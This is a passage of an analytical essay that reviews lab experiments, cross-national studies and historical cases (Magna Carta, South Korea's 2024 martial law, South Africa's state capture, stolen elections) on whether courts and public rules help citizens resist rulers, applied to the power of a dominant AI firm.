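Cason and Mui conclude that leaders have good reason to make their subordinates' conversations observable. They mention a Chinese rule that required microblog users to prove their identity before posting. A firm that carried people's messages under their own names wouldn't need such a rule.

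If Ann and Ben stopped sending honest messages because the firm was reading them, they would be in roughly the same position as the students who couldn't send messages. In the die games, leaders transgressed in 88% of rounds without messages and 53% of rounds with private ones. Sending messages that the firm can read could even be worse than sending none, since some people in Ben's position would write honestly and be punished for it. This is an extrapolation, because the leader couldn't read the messages in any of the repeated games.

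The leaders in these experiments also couldn't alter the citizens' messages, but a firm could. If the firm changed Ben's "yes" to "no", Ann would probably stay at home. Ben would then challenge alone and conclude that Ann was unreliable, and neither would have a reason to suspect the firm.

The citizens needed very little privacy, however. A single yes-or-no message that the leader couldn't read reduced transgression by 17 to 35 percentage points, depending on the version of the game. People can exchange a message that short in a corridor or through a rival's app, so a firm would have to watch nearly every channel to stop them. But reaching two million people this way is far harder than reaching two, and none of these games shows how private promises between neighbours could add up to a national movement.

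### When resistance needs more people

Weingast's game has only two citizens, and a challenge fails unless both join, so neither can leave the work to the other, as people in larger groups can. Ackert, Gillette and Rider (2011), in *Cooperating to Resist Coercion*, studied this problem with 75 students in groups of five. Each student began every round with 25 "francs", worth five dollars. One student in each group demanded the same amount from each of the other four, who could pay as much as they liked into a resistance fund. If the fund reached a threshold, nobody had to meet the demand. Contributors never got their money back, so each would have liked the other three to fill the fund.

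The groups defeated 56% of demands when the threshold was 13 francs and 33% when it was 29, although resistance was often still worthwhile at the higher threshold. If the demand was 10 francs each, for example, four people could save 40 francs by contributing 29 between them. The students making the demands seem to have understood their advantage, since the median demand rose from 8 francs to 10. They earned 1.7 times as much as the others with the lower threshold and 3.5 times as much with the higher one.

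Successful resistance also became less common in later rounds. Ackert and colleagues describe the students' forecasts of the fund as remarkably accurate, so resistance probably didn't fail because people misjudged each other. If people expect a small fund, they contribute little, and the forecast comes true. A public signal might help a group escape this, but only if it made each member expect larger contributions from the others.

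The students' sense of fairness also seems to have mattered. Another researcher's earlier version of the game, in which the person making demands started with nothing, produced little resistance. Ackert and colleagues suspect that the other players tolerated demands that made everyone's earnings more equal.

### Whether the threat of overthrow restrains elites

Almost a fifth of the world's written constitutions give people an explicit right to resist their government. Supporters of these clauses hope rulers will behave better if the constitution reminds the public of its collective power. *Do Rights to Resistance Discipline the Elites?* (Chatziathanasiou, Hippel and Kurschilgen, 2020) tested whether a threat of overthrow has that effect.

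Researchers put 378 students into groups of six and ranked each group by lottery. Every round, the computer paired the members at random, and each chose whether to claim a prize or concede it. If one claimed and the other conceded, the claimant got 10 tokens and the other got 1. If both claimed or both conceded, they got nothing. The screen highlighted the outcome in which the higher-ranked player claimed and the lower-ranked player conceded, so the three highest-ranked players usually did well as long as people followed the highlighting.

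In some groups, players could give part of their winnings to their partner. In some, they could also overthrow the ranking, because the computer held a new lottery if all three pairs failed to agree in the same round. Low-ranked players could therefore refuse to concede until they got another chance at the top, and high-ranked players could try to prevent this by sharing more.

The average gift from high-ranked players was 2.06 tokens where overthrow was possible and 1.99 where it was impossible, a difference well within chance. Of the 15 groups where both gifts and overthrow were possible, 14 unseated their first elite. Over time, members of the original elite earned about 3.4 tokens a round in these groups, compared with about 4.9 where nobody could remove them.

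Six of the 15 groups had no more overthrows after round 25. In that half of the game, their high-ranked players gave away 2.5 tokens on average, compared with 1.4 in the other groups, and still earned more, because lower-ranked players accepted a ranking that gave them a fair share. These high-ranked players had already been more generous in the first half, before they held those positions, so they hadn't learned generosity from seeing others overthrown. Chatziathanasiou and colleagues conclude that overthrows selected better elites instead of making the existing ones behave better. If the threat of resistance usually works this way, it will do little against a firm that cannot be replaced.

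They attribute the elites' failure to short-sightedness, but free-riding could also explain it. A gift from one high-ranked player helps all three keep their positions, but only the giver pays for it, so each may have hoped that the others would keep the low-ranked players content. A single dominant firm gets the whole benefit of its own restraint, so it might respond to a credible threat better than these students did. The result is therefore stronger evidence about a privileged class than about one ruler or company.

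The experiment also couldn't show whether writing the right down makes a difference, because no group had a written right. The players either could overthrow the ranking or couldn't, and the instructions told them which. A later version has a more accurate title, *Does the threat of overthrow discipline the elites?*

### Rules that nobody enforces

The highlighted outcome in that game is the closest any of these experiments comes to a law, because everyone could see it but nobody had to obey it. Its effect is unclear, since no groups played without the highlighting. Without gifts or overthrows, pairs agreed 47% of the time. Selfish players who ignored the highlighting would agree only 17% of the time in equilibrium, so it may have helped a good deal, but players tossing coins would have agreed half the time.

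Following the highlighting would give one player 1 token and the other 10, and many players evidently refused. When the winners could share, agreement rose to 67%. Chatziathanasiou and colleagues cite earlier experiments with a similar pattern. Focal points work well when people's interests coincide, but even a tiny difference in payoffs weakens them considerably. When the difference is large, even an explicit recommendation fails, because the players who would get less refuse to follow it.

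This is discouraging for a court that wants Ben to defend Ann, since his interests conflict with hers much more sharply than that. If its judgment describes only Ann's loss, the court is asking Ben to make a sacrifice for someone else's benefit. It may have a better chance of persuading him if it also explains what the same power would allow the leader to do to him.

None of the resistance games included a court. A court would have had little to do, because everyone saw exactly what the leader had done and what each person lost. There were no disputed facts for a judge to settle and no private knowledge to make public. Real citizens are usually less informed than these students and risk far more, since a student who challenged alone lost only a small sum of money.

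Experimenters avoid words like "law" and "ruler" because people bring their own ideas about institutions into the laboratory, which makes the results harder to interpret. But this neutral wording also leaves out something a court needs, because a real ruling relies on those ideas, including people's memories of what their neighbours did after the last ruling.

A closer test of the theory would keep Weingast's payoffs but give each citizen only a vague impression of what the leader had done. A judge would then announce whether the leader had broken a rule. Some groups would hear the announcement together, while in others each citizen would receive it privately. In some sessions, the leader would choose the judge.

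## Cross-national statistics and surveys of citizens

The laboratory games left out courts and constitutions. Most countries have both, so researchers can count how often real rulers break the rules and record what happens next. But they cannot assign courts to countries at random, so even a strong pattern in the data has several possible explanations.

### Presidents who try to stay

Presidential term limits make a good test because almost anyone can tell when a president has broken one. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, surveyed countries whose constitutions have limited presidents' terms at any time since 2000. They found 234 occasions, in 106 countries, when a president reached the limit, and 60 attempts to get around it, of which 40 worked. They say about a third of presidents tried, although 60 out of 234 is closer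 to a quarter.

| Main strategy | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Have a court reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution, though an earlier study had found nine leaders who did so between 1870 and 1993. Versteeg and colleagues think the presidents avoided this because term limits are so clear that anyone can tell when a president's time is up. They contrast term limits with free speech in China, where the government routinely violates the constitution's speech clause and has never amended it. When Xi Jinping wanted more than two terms, however, the legislature removed the limit years before he reached it.

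This fits Weingast's argument that people can act together against a violation they all recognise. Presidents may also have wanted legal cover for other reasons, such as keeping nervous officials on their side. A dominant firm has no term of office, so there is no date when everyone expects it to give up power. A statute could create a similar line, for example by capping the share of government offices that one company's systems may run.

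Only one national court in this survey, Colombia's, stopped an attempt, and Niger's tried but failed. In 30% of the successful cases, courts helped the president stay, usually by interpreting the term limit so that it didn't apply or by accepting that a new constitution had restarted the count of the president's terms. Popular resistance defeated most of the attempts that failed. It was most effective when parties, students, unions, businesses and clergy joined forces. Versteeg and colleagues conclude that opponents of a president who wants to stay should build broad coalitions and organise protests rather than rely on judges.

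The results support the focal-point theory's claim about clear rules better than its claim about courts. A clear term limit, and the public process of amending it, seem to have given people something to rally around. There is much less evidence that people were waiting for a judge to tell them the president had broken the rule, and with a rule this simple they hardly needed one. Courts should matter more where violations are hard to see, but evidence from term limits can't test that.

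How the researchers counted attempts may also exaggerate the role of protest. If a president never made a formal proposal, they looked at whether he had taken concrete steps and whether his plan had caused unrest. A plan that a president quietly dropped because his party wouldn't vote for it could go uncounted, while one he dropped after demonstrations would count as a failed attempt. They say only a few cases required this judgment.

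The success rates don't show which strategy works best either, because presidents choose the strategy that suits them. A president who has filled the constitutional court with allies asks the court and usually wins. One who controls neither the court nor enough of the legislature may not try.

### Attempts that never happen

Jerry Rawlings, a former president of Ghana, admitted that he had wanted to stay past his term but never tried because he knew he would fail. Versteeg and colleagues reasonably don't count this as an attempt. But if Rawlings expected the public to stop him, the threat of resistance succeeded completely, and this case is missing from the tally of successes.

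Suppose 100 presidents all want to stay in office. Sixty know that the public would throw them out, so they retire. The other 40 try to stay. Thirty of them have judged correctly that nobody will resist, and 10 have misjudged and are removed. The records would show that resistance defeated a quarter of all attempts, although resistance or the threat of it removed 70 of the 100 presidents. Records of attempts leave out the rulers who were deterred, so there are fewer cases to study when deterrence works well.

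Courts have the same problem. If everyone expected a court to strike down any attempt and the public to back the ruling, no president would try, and the court would never have stopped anyone. A court that always obliged the president would never have stopped anyone either. The fact that only one court stopped an attempt is therefore weak evidence of how many deterred one. There is more direct evidence that courts often helped presidents, but it comes from countries where presidents thought an attempt was worth making, and those countries probably had the most obliging judges.

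The 174 occasions without a recorded attempt can't settle the matter, because some of those presidents were tired, ill or content to leave. Probably only a few were as frank as Rawlings.

*Can Courts be Bulwarks of Democracy?* (Staton, Reenock and colleagues, 2018) describes research suggesting that judges often defer to governments in prominent cases because they fear defiance or dismissal. If judges rule against a government only when they expect it to obey, governments will seem very obedient. In the paper's theoretical model, courts help to keep the peace by making leaders less willing to take suspicious actions and the opposition slower to react to them. A country with a good court might therefore have fewer protests than a country with a bad one, even if its people were more willing to protest.

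### Rights with organisations behind them

Most constitutional rights are much vaguer than term limits, and governments ignore many of them. The legal scholars Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg compared the rights in countries' constitutions with how governments behaved. They found that writing a right into a constitution makes more difference if people exercise it through organisations such as parties, unions or churches. It makes little difference for rights that people exercise alone, such as free speech.

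Their explanation is that a union has members, money and a strong reason to defend the right to form unions, whereas someone arrested for a remark may have nobody to help them. A constitutional right gives the union's members a shared reason to act, but much of their confidence that others will act too comes from the union itself. The protests against presidents who tried to stay in office seem to have worked the same way, since unions, students and clergy were already organised.

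This finding also has a selection problem, because countries with strong unions are more likely to write union rights into their constitutions and might have respected those rights anyway. It is still a reason to be cautious about relying on individual rights against a dominant AI firm. For example, the right to an explanation of an automated decision belongs to the individual who was refused a permit. That right would probably be more secure if a tenants' association or a union could also enforce it.

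### Election observers and protest

Election observers are even weaker than courts, since they can't give orders and can only watch the voting and publish a report. Chicago Policy Review's *Creating Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2014) summarises research by Susan Hyde and Nikolay Marinov on whether these reports affect what citizens do. Hyde and Marinov start from the idea that governments hold clean elections when they fear the protests that would follow dirty ones.

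In a new democracy, that fear may not be enough. If the opposition alleges fraud after every defeat, a government gains little by being honest, and citizens can't tell a real complaint from a bad loser's. A report from reputable observers can help them tell the difference. A negative report gives people grounds to protest together, and a positive one makes it harder for a bad loser to rally protesters.

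Hyde and Marinov found that protests after elections were more likely, and lasted longer, when international observers had criticised the election. This bears more directly than the term-limit survey on the claim that a powerless institution can tell people when to act. But observers presumably write their harshest reports about the worst elections, and people who saw officials stuff ballot boxes might protest without reading any report. To separate the effect of the reports from that of the fraud, researchers would need to compare elections with equally bad fraud but different reports, and fraud is hard to measure because the people who commit it hide it.

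### Courts and the survival of democracies

If effective courts and rights help citizens restrain their rulers, democracies that have them should last longer. Reenock, Staton and Radean (2013), in *Legal Institutions and Democratic Survival*, tested this on the world's democracies between 1961 and 2000. Their main analysis covered 128 periods of democracy, 39 of which ended in breakdown. They drew explicitly on Weingast and argued that a court decision could be a focal point, like a constitution, provided the judges were at least minimally independent of the government.

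They measured whether the rules worked in practice by the share of a country's money that people don't keep as cash. If the money supply is worth 100 and people hold 20 of it in notes and coins, the score is 0.8. Their reasoning was that people put their savings in banks when they trust the state not to take the money.

Raising the score by one standard deviation, from below average to average, added about 10 years to a democracy's expected life at an income of $1,000 a head and nearly 40 years at $3,000. The published coefficients imply that a rise of 0.1 in the score lowers the risk of breakdown at any given time by about a quarter in the poorer country and by nearly two-fifths in the richer one. A higher score brought little or no benefit below about $770 a head. A measure of judicial independence produced a similar pattern.

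Reenock and colleagues explain the difference by the bargain between rich and poor. In a wealthy enough country, both sides can find a level of redistribution they prefer to fighting, and courts can help them keep to it. In a very poor country there may be no such level, and then courts have no agreement to protect. The researchers conclude that legal reform may work least well where democracies are in most danger.

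The estimates of extra years are less precise than they sound, because the main model estimates 13 coefficients from only 39 breakdowns. Breakdowns are also an indirect measure of whether governments obey courts. The study counted a country as a democracy as long as repeated, contested elections filled its main offices, so a government could ignore many rulings without causing a breakdown. Even a state where a private firm made every important decision would count as a surviving democracy if it still held contested elections.

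Causation might also run the other way, since people who expect a coup may take their money out of the bank. Reenock and colleagues replied that this wouldn't explain why the effect was larger in richer countries. The result also held when they used scores from up to three periods earlier, and when they used only the first score from each period of democracy. They then tried to isolate differences in property rights that politics couldn't have caused, using geography and the number of heavy-seeded wild grasses and large tameable animals native to a region. The result held again, but this last test isn't very convincing, because grasses and animals have shaped societies in many ways other than through property rights.

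### Strong courts and ready citizens

The main obstacle remains after all these checks: effective courts and a public ready to resist tend to occur together. The bank-savings score even combines the two. It measures how far people trust the government to keep its promises, and they might do so because of the judges or because they know their neighbours would riot if it seized their savings.

Independent courts and a public ready to resist also tend to develop together. Staton and colleagues found that judges' independence in practice grew quickly in the 20 years after a country became democratic and kept rising until it had been a democracy for 50 or 60 years, while the guarantees of independence in written constitutions hardly changed. Independence in practice was also highest where the largest governing and opposition parties were close in size. A people that has driven out a dictator is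 probably readier than most to resist the next one, and it also acquires independent courts over the following decades. Researchers studying a stable democracy with respected judges therefore can't easily tell what the courts and the public have each contributed.

The theory predicts this overlap. If rulings help people resist, and the prospect of resistance protects judges, each will strengthen the other. But the same correlation would appear if rulers feared only public resistance and tolerated judges because they were harmless. A sudden change in one without the other would be more informative, for example if a government replaced the judges overnight while the public remained as ready to resist as before. The two rarely change independently, though, because a government that expects public resistance is less likely to attack the judges.

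Autocracies had given their judges about as many written guarantees as democracies did, so the wording doesn't seem to have been the main reason courts became more independent after a transition. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to restrain a dominant firm by drafting a better statute.

### What citizens think of their constitution

A constitution can coordinate people only if they know roughly what it forbids. In *The Contours of Constitutional Approval*, Stephanopoulos and Versteeg asked about 2,000 Americans in 2014 how strongly they approved of the federal constitution and of their own state's. Approval averaged 7.8 out of 10 for the federal constitution and 6.7 for the state constitutions.

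The researchers also asked people which provisions they wanted, and checked each state constitution for 29 provisions. People whose state constitution matched their wishes approved of it no more than people whose constitution didn't. Approval rose with familiarity and with pride in one's state or country. Moving from the lowest to the highest level of either was associated with an increase in approval of about three points.

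This fits Russell Hardin's view that a constitution lasts because people have coordinated on it, whatever they think of its contents. It gives less support to the idea that citizens will defend particular limits, since someone may be proud of the constitution and still not notice, or mind, when a president breaks one of its clauses. Stephanopoulos and Versteeg measured approval and didn't ask what people would do to defend the document. Pride may also lead people to learn about their constitution, so teaching them about it might raise approval less than the correlation suggests.

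Black respondents were also consistently less satisfied with their constitutions than other respondents, even after the researchers allowed for income, education and other differences.

### Citizens who read the same ruling differently

Party loyalty is a more serious threat to the claim that a ruling gives everyone the same signal. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between pairs of invented candidates, some of whom held undemocratic positions, such as that officials should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges appointed by the other party. Only a small fraction of voters put democratic principles ahead of their party and its policies, and polarisation made this even rarer.

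Most of these voters probably did not favour breaking the rules, but punishing their own candidate meant helping to elect someone whose policies they disliked. Their own candidate's policies work like the share of the loot that keeps Ben quiet under divide-and-conquer. The candidates were imaginary, so people may behave differently in a real scandal. On the other hand, people who protest can lose their jobs, a risk that survey respondents did not face.

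Loyal voters may also honestly disagree about whether there has been a violation. In the model that Staton and colleagues built, a leader sometimes has good reason to bend the rules, as in a real emergency, and sometimes only pretends to. His supporter can't tell which. She can accept the emergency measures or fight them. Suppose keeping the agreed rules is worth 1 to her, a false emergency costs her *k*, and a fight costs her *v* on average. If the leader would declare an emergency whether or not there was one, she accepts when she thinks the chance that it is real is at least

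1 − *v*/*k*.

If *v* is 0.5 and *k* is 2, she accepts when she is at least 75% sure.

Suppose that Ann and Ben face this choice and belong to different parties. Ben likes the leader and is 90% sure that the emergency is real, while Ann is 50% sure. Then a court rules against the measures. If both believe that the court strikes down eight in ten false emergencies and only one in ten real ones, Ben's estimate falls to 53% and Ann's to 11%. Both estimates are now well below 75%, so both people are willing to fight. As the theory predicts, the ruling has led people with very different initial views to the same choice.

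But if Ben thinks the judges belong to the other party and would have ruled against his leader anyway, he learns nothing from the ruling. He is still 90% sure, and he accepts the measures. It is common knowledge that the court ruled against the leader, but not that the leader did anything wrong.

Ann may then stay at home too. In the stag hunt where lone challengers go to jail, she has to be about 89% sure that Ben will join her, and she knows he dismisses the ruling. If half the people in a country dismiss it as Ben does, at most half will attack, so any regime that falls only when more than half attack will survive. Such a regime only has to persuade its own supporters that the court is an enemy, and doesn't need to hide the judgment or forge another one.

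The same reasoning suggests that a ruling against the leader could still work if his own party appointed the judges, because Ben can't easily blame it on bias and Ann knows that he can't. A unanimous decision by judges from both parties would also be hard to dismiss. Court rulings are therefore weaker signals when one party appoints all the judges, even if those judges are scrupulously fair.

A dominant firm doesn't run for office, so party loyalty might have less influence on how people judge a ruling against it. But the firm could gain loyal supporters by taking sides. If it also supplied people's AI assistants, it could tell Ben which party had appointed the judges and not tell Ann. Both would have accurate information, but they would be less likely to act together.

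## Country cases in which an institution did or did not rally resistance

A detailed history can sometimes show whether strong courts or public resistance came first, which cross-national statistics rarely do. If soldiers ignored an order before any institution condemned it, the condemnation can't be why they ignored it.

### Two versions of Magna Carta

England set written limits on its king in 1215 and again in 1225. The first failed within three months, but the second lasted. Leeson and Suarez (2016), in *An economic analysis of Magna Carta*, used this difference to examine Weingast's theory. They argue that a written limit holds only if it is clear and public, benefits both the ruler and the people who made the bargain, and protects every group whose help a rebellion would need.

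King John had taxed his barons heavily to pay for failed wars in France. In 1215 they rebelled and seized London, and John accepted a charter of 63 chapters to get it back. It protected barons, clergy, knights and towns, so all the groups that mattered had a stake in it. But John promised to abolish "evil customs" in the royal forests without naming any, and to return property he had taken "unjustly" without defining the word. Few people could check the wording, because copies reached only a handful of communities.

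The charter also set up a court of 25 barons that could seize the king's property if he broke the charter's terms. John preferred another war to living under such a court.

King John died in 1216. The regents for his nine-year-old son, Henry III, reissued Magna Carta without the barons' court or the clauses on seized property. A separate Charter of the Forest replaced the vague promise about "evil customs" with detailed rules, and county courts were instructed to read the charters aloud in full. In 1225 Henry needed an army to defend his French lands, and the barons agreed to pay for it if he reissued the charter under his own seal.

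The version without an enforcement body therefore outlasted the version with one. This supports Weingast's view that a shared list of forbidden acts can work without a special enforcer, but it also shows the value of giving the ruler something in return. A dominant AI firm might similarly accept limits in exchange for public contracts or a licence to operate, but fight a regulator that could seize its data centres at will.

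Leeson and Suarez also describe a charter that protected too few people. In 1201 King John confirmed the rights of England's small Jewish community to live and own property there. In 1290 Edward I expelled the Jews, which barons had asked him to do in return for their consent to a tax. No other group had a stake in the Jewish charter, and the barons stood to gain if the king broke it, just as Ben gains when the leader robs only Ann.

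The comparison between 1215 and 1225 is imperfect because the circumstances had changed. By 1225 John was dead, the barons had lost a civil war, and they were dealing with a young king who needed their money. Leeson and Suarez also knew which charter had failed before they looked for its defects. Later kings confirmed the 1225 charter several times, which could mean that it was secure or that kings repeatedly needed reminding of it.

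### Seoul, 3 December 2024

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on live television. The opposition controlled the National Assembly, had cut his budget, and had repeatedly moved to impeach his officials. His decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's meetings, and he sent soldiers and police to the Assembly building.

CSIS's *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea* explains that under Article 77 of the constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly's members ask him to. The Assembly has 300 members, so 151 of them had to get into the chamber. Police blocked the gates, and lawmakers climbed over the fences. The Korea Times (2024) reported the testimony of the special forces commander, Kwak, that Yoon had phoned and told him to "break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out"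 before enough of them arrived.

Just after one in the morning, all 190 lawmakers inside the National Assembly voted to end martial law. Soldiers near one of the gates had left by 1:12. The cabinet lifted the decree about six hours after Yoon announced it.

Yoon's own address gave the public the signal, since everyone who saw it knew that the rest of the country was hearing the same news. Rising and Kim (2024) report in *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* that people streamed into the streets after the address. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, then livestreamed himself climbing the Assembly's wall and asked viewers to come and help. The video drew more than 2.75 million views, according to Yuting Alina He's *How livestreaming helped save South Korean democracy*, an opinion piece that relies partly on YouTube comments. Nobody knows how many of the roughly 2,000 people at the main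 gate came because of the video.

No court had ruled on the decree by then, but people evidently understood what was happening without a ruling. Many older Koreans remembered the military government of the 1980s. Prospect traces the constitutional rules on martial law to the democratic transition of 1987, which followed decades of protest and an army massacre in the city of Gwangju. Those rules also let the Assembly end martial law by a vote, which made it an obvious place for the crowd to go, much as Grand Central was for Schelling's students.

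### Soldiers who were slow

Some of the most useful refusals came long before the vote. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes Colonel Kim Moon-sang, whose approval the army's helicopters needed to enter Seoul's airspace. He refused three times, including at 22:46, because nobody would clearly explain why they were coming. This delayed them by about 40 minutes, so they landed about 80 minutes before the vote instead of about two hours before it. Kim was applying an ordinary rule about flights, and neither the Assembly's vote nor a court ruling can have influenced him.

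All seven members of one army command's legal office also opposed an order to seize the election commission's servers. Outside the Assembly, Kwak halted his troops after field commanders told him that they couldn't proceed. The Korea Times (2024) separately reported that about 40 of 200 soldiers from another command entered the grounds and that none reached the main building.

These officers behaved much like the foot-dragging officials in Dragu and Polborn's model, but their motives are hard to establish, because a soldier blocked by a crowd can be just as late as one who is stalling. Won praises Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who told his troops not to cross a bridge leading to the Assembly. Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports that prosecutors charged him in August 2026 with taking part in the insurrection. They say he sent soldiers with batons towards the Assembly and didn't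 immediately withdraw them when his commander ordered the removal of lawmakers. His lawyers say he thought it was an unannounced drill and held his men back on purpose. An earlier special prosecutor had accepted that his response was passive or amounted to refusal.

Won credits the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, with ignoring orders to arrest lawmakers. But Cho also sent police to close off the Assembly, and a court later sentenced him to 12 years in prison.

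38 North emphasises the legislature, arguing that it played a part that theories of coups usually reserve for the army. GIGA, a German research institute, by contrast cites a scholarly consensus that a president can seize extra powers this way only with at least tacit support from the security forces. The timing fits both views. The soldiers moved slowly and a crowd helped keep the building open long enough for legislators to vote, and the vote then gave every soldier the same reason to withdraw.

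If software had controlled the airspace over Seoul, the outcome would have depended on who controlled the software that night. It might have approved a military flight in seconds, or refused every flight without a stated purpose, as Kim did, if someone had written that rule into it.

### Removing the president

Yoon's party was slower to turn against him than the crowd. Eighteen of its 108 lawmakers had voted to end martial law, but Good Authority recounts that the party then boycotted the first impeachment vote. A week later, on 14 December, the Assembly impeached him by 204 votes to 85, which suspended him until the Constitutional Court could decide whether to remove him.

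In January Yoon used his presidential guards to resist arrest. Officers with a judge's warrant faced armed men who answered to the president. The police eventually detained him, but for a time the court's power to enforce the warrant depended on which armed officials would give way.

On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed Yoon by eight votes to none. The presidential office lowered its flag 20 minutes later, according to ICONnect. The ruling was well suited to be a public signal. Yoon had appointed one of the judges and his party had nominated another, so his supporters couldn't easily blame the result on bias. A judge read it aloud in plain words: "The respondent, President Yoon Seok-yeol, is dismissed." In *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, Hong thinks the judges chose unanimity and plain language to persuade a divided public. The judges also criticised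 the opposition for failing to seek compromise. Yoon's party, which had refused to vote in December, said that it "humbly" accepted the decision.

By then, however, Yoon had been out of power for nearly four months, and he could have defied the court only with help from officials who no longer worked for him. Most of the people in the dispute were prepared to obey the ruling, so it doesn't show that the court could have stopped the soldiers in December. In Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, the judges credited the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who did their duties passively.

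In February 2026 a district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection. The appeals court is due to rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026), and prosecutors are again seeking the death penalty. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year term for bypassing the cabinet, falsifying the martial law proclamation and resisting arrest, the first final verdict against him, according to Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that in December 2026 an appeals court cut another sentence from 30 years to 23, in a case about drones Yoon sent over Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law.

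Long prison sentences should make the next general more reluctant to join a coup, as Dragu and Polborn's model predicts. The charges against Colonel Cho could have the opposite effect on officers who have already sent their troops. If an officer expects to be tried even if he drags his feet, he has more reason to refuse at the outset, but once his troops are out he also has more reason to want the coup to succeed.

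Yoon made resistance easier by announcing his plan on television before his soldiers had secured the Assembly. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* explains that the trial court spared him the death penalty partly because his plan was not very sophisticated and there had been efforts to limit the use of live ammunition and direct force. A more careful ruler would have tried to keep lawmakers at home before announcing the plan.

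### South Africa and the Gupta family

South Africans took years to respond to a transgression that nobody had announced. The Gupta brothers, who had businesses in mining, media and computers, were friends of President Jacob Zuma and business partners of one of his sons. In March 2016 the deputy finance minister, Mcebisi Jonas, said publicly that the family had offered him the post of finance minister. If he was right, a private family was filling cabinet posts while elections, courts and parliament carried on as before, a situation South Africans called "state capture".

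The Constitutional Court ruled against Zuma on another matter that month. He had used public money to add a swimming pool, a cattle enclosure and other comforts to his home at Nkandla, and the Public Protector, an official who investigates misconduct in government, had told him to repay part of it. The judges held unanimously that her orders were binding unless a court set them aside, and that Zuma had failed to uphold the constitution. He eventually paid the money. But his party, the African National Congress (ANC), continued to support him, and in April 2016 parliament voted 233 to 143 against removing him.

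The Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, was finishing *State of Capture* (2016), her report on the Guptas, as her term ended. Zuma went to court to delay its publication and then gave up. The report contained Jonas's account and phone records that placed the head of the state electricity company in the Guptas' suburb 19 times in just over three months. Madonsela ordered a judicial inquiry, which Zuma couldn't simply ignore because of the Nkandla ruling. He fought the order in court for more than a year and lost.

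The Guptas' holding company had hired Bell Pottinger, a British public relations firm, which promoted the message that "white monopoly capital" was the real force holding back black South Africans. The message had some truth because the country was extremely unequal, and it let Zuma's supporters dismiss his critics as defenders of white wealth. People could then read the same report and draw opposite conclusions about who had done wrong.

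In 2017 journalists obtained a huge collection of emails from inside the Guptas' businesses and published stories from it for months. The emails showed how the family dealt with ministers and state companies, and they also exposed more of Bell Pottinger's work. A British trade association expelled the firm in September, and it collapsed within days.

In August 2017 parliament voted again on removing Zuma, this time by secret ballot. He survived by 198 votes to 177. The opposition held only 151 seats, so at least 26 members of his own party must have voted against him. The leaks and a credit downgrade had weakened him since the open vote of 2016, so secrecy was probably not the only reason for the change. Still, the result fits what Cason and Mui found about anonymity.

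The ANC finally acted to protect itself after losing control of Johannesburg and Pretoria in the 2016 local elections. In December 2017 its delegates elected Cyril Ramaphosa as leader over Zuma's preferred candidate, by 2,440 votes to 2,261. The party then told Zuma to resign, and in February 2018 he did so rather than face a vote he would have lost.

The court, the Public Protector and the press gave Zuma's opponents evidence and made him harder to defend. But if 90 delegates had voted the other way, the party would have chosen a leader much closer to him, despite the same judgment, report and emails. Crediting the institutions with the outcome is therefore risky, though Ramaphosa would probably have found it harder to win without them.

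The Guptas were also weaker than a dominant AI firm would be. In 2016, South Africa's four largest banks closed the accounts of the Guptas' companies, and KPMG stopped auditing them. Hadfield and Weingast describe this kind of private punishment. Banks would find it much harder to drop a firm whose software ran their payments, and journalists might never see the emails of a company that handled everyone else's email.

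### Stolen elections

Election fraud can give people with many separate complaints one that they all share at the same time. The political scientist Joshua Tucker argued this in "Enough!" (2007) about the revolutions in Serbia in 2000, Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005. In ordinary times, someone cheated by a corrupt official has little to gain by protesting and is likely to be alone. After a stolen election, people expect others to be angry too, so protesting seems less dangerous. It is also more likely to succeed, because a big enough crowd could bring down the government at once.

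In Ukraine, the Supreme Court ruled on a disputed election after mass protests had begun. The official result of the November 2004 presidential runoff contradicted exit polls, and huge crowds occupied the centre of Kyiv the next day. Nearly two weeks later, the court annulled the result and ordered a new vote, which the opposition won. The crowds probably made it easier for the judges to rule as they did, and the ruling gave both sides a date and a procedure for ending the standoff.

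The crowds also needed organisers. In *Constitutional Entrepreneurship and Civil Resistance*, Ammons (2026) describes how the Serbian movement Otpor built about 130 local branches and drew people in with music and mockery of the regime. When Slobodan Milošević refused to accept defeat in 2000, Serbs who wanted to act already knew whom to join.

Venezuela's opposition prepared even more thoroughly for the presidential election of July 2024. Voting machines there print a tally at each polling station, and party witnesses are entitled to a copy. Volunteers collected and scanned more than four-fifths of the tallies and put them online. These tallies showed that Edmundo González had beaten President Nicolás Maduro by about two to one. The electoral authority declared Maduro the winner and never published results for each polling station. Anyone with an internet connection could check the opposition's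 figures, and everyone knew that they were public.

People protested across the country. The security forces stayed loyal, about two dozen people died, and the government said it had arrested more than 2,000. It also encouraged people to report protesters through a state app made for complaints about public services. The supreme court, which Maduro's allies controlled, certified his victory in August. González fled to Spain, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025. He stayed in power until American forces captured him a year later, when his vice-president took over.

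A vote count is a poor measure of a regime's strength, θ in the regime-change game. Venezuelans learned from the tallies very precisely how many people opposed Maduro, but not how many of his soldiers would refuse to fire. Someone could be certain that two-thirds of the country agreed with her and still expect a protest to fail. The tallies would have threatened Maduro more if they had also changed what his officers expected of each other.

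### Hungary's tilted election

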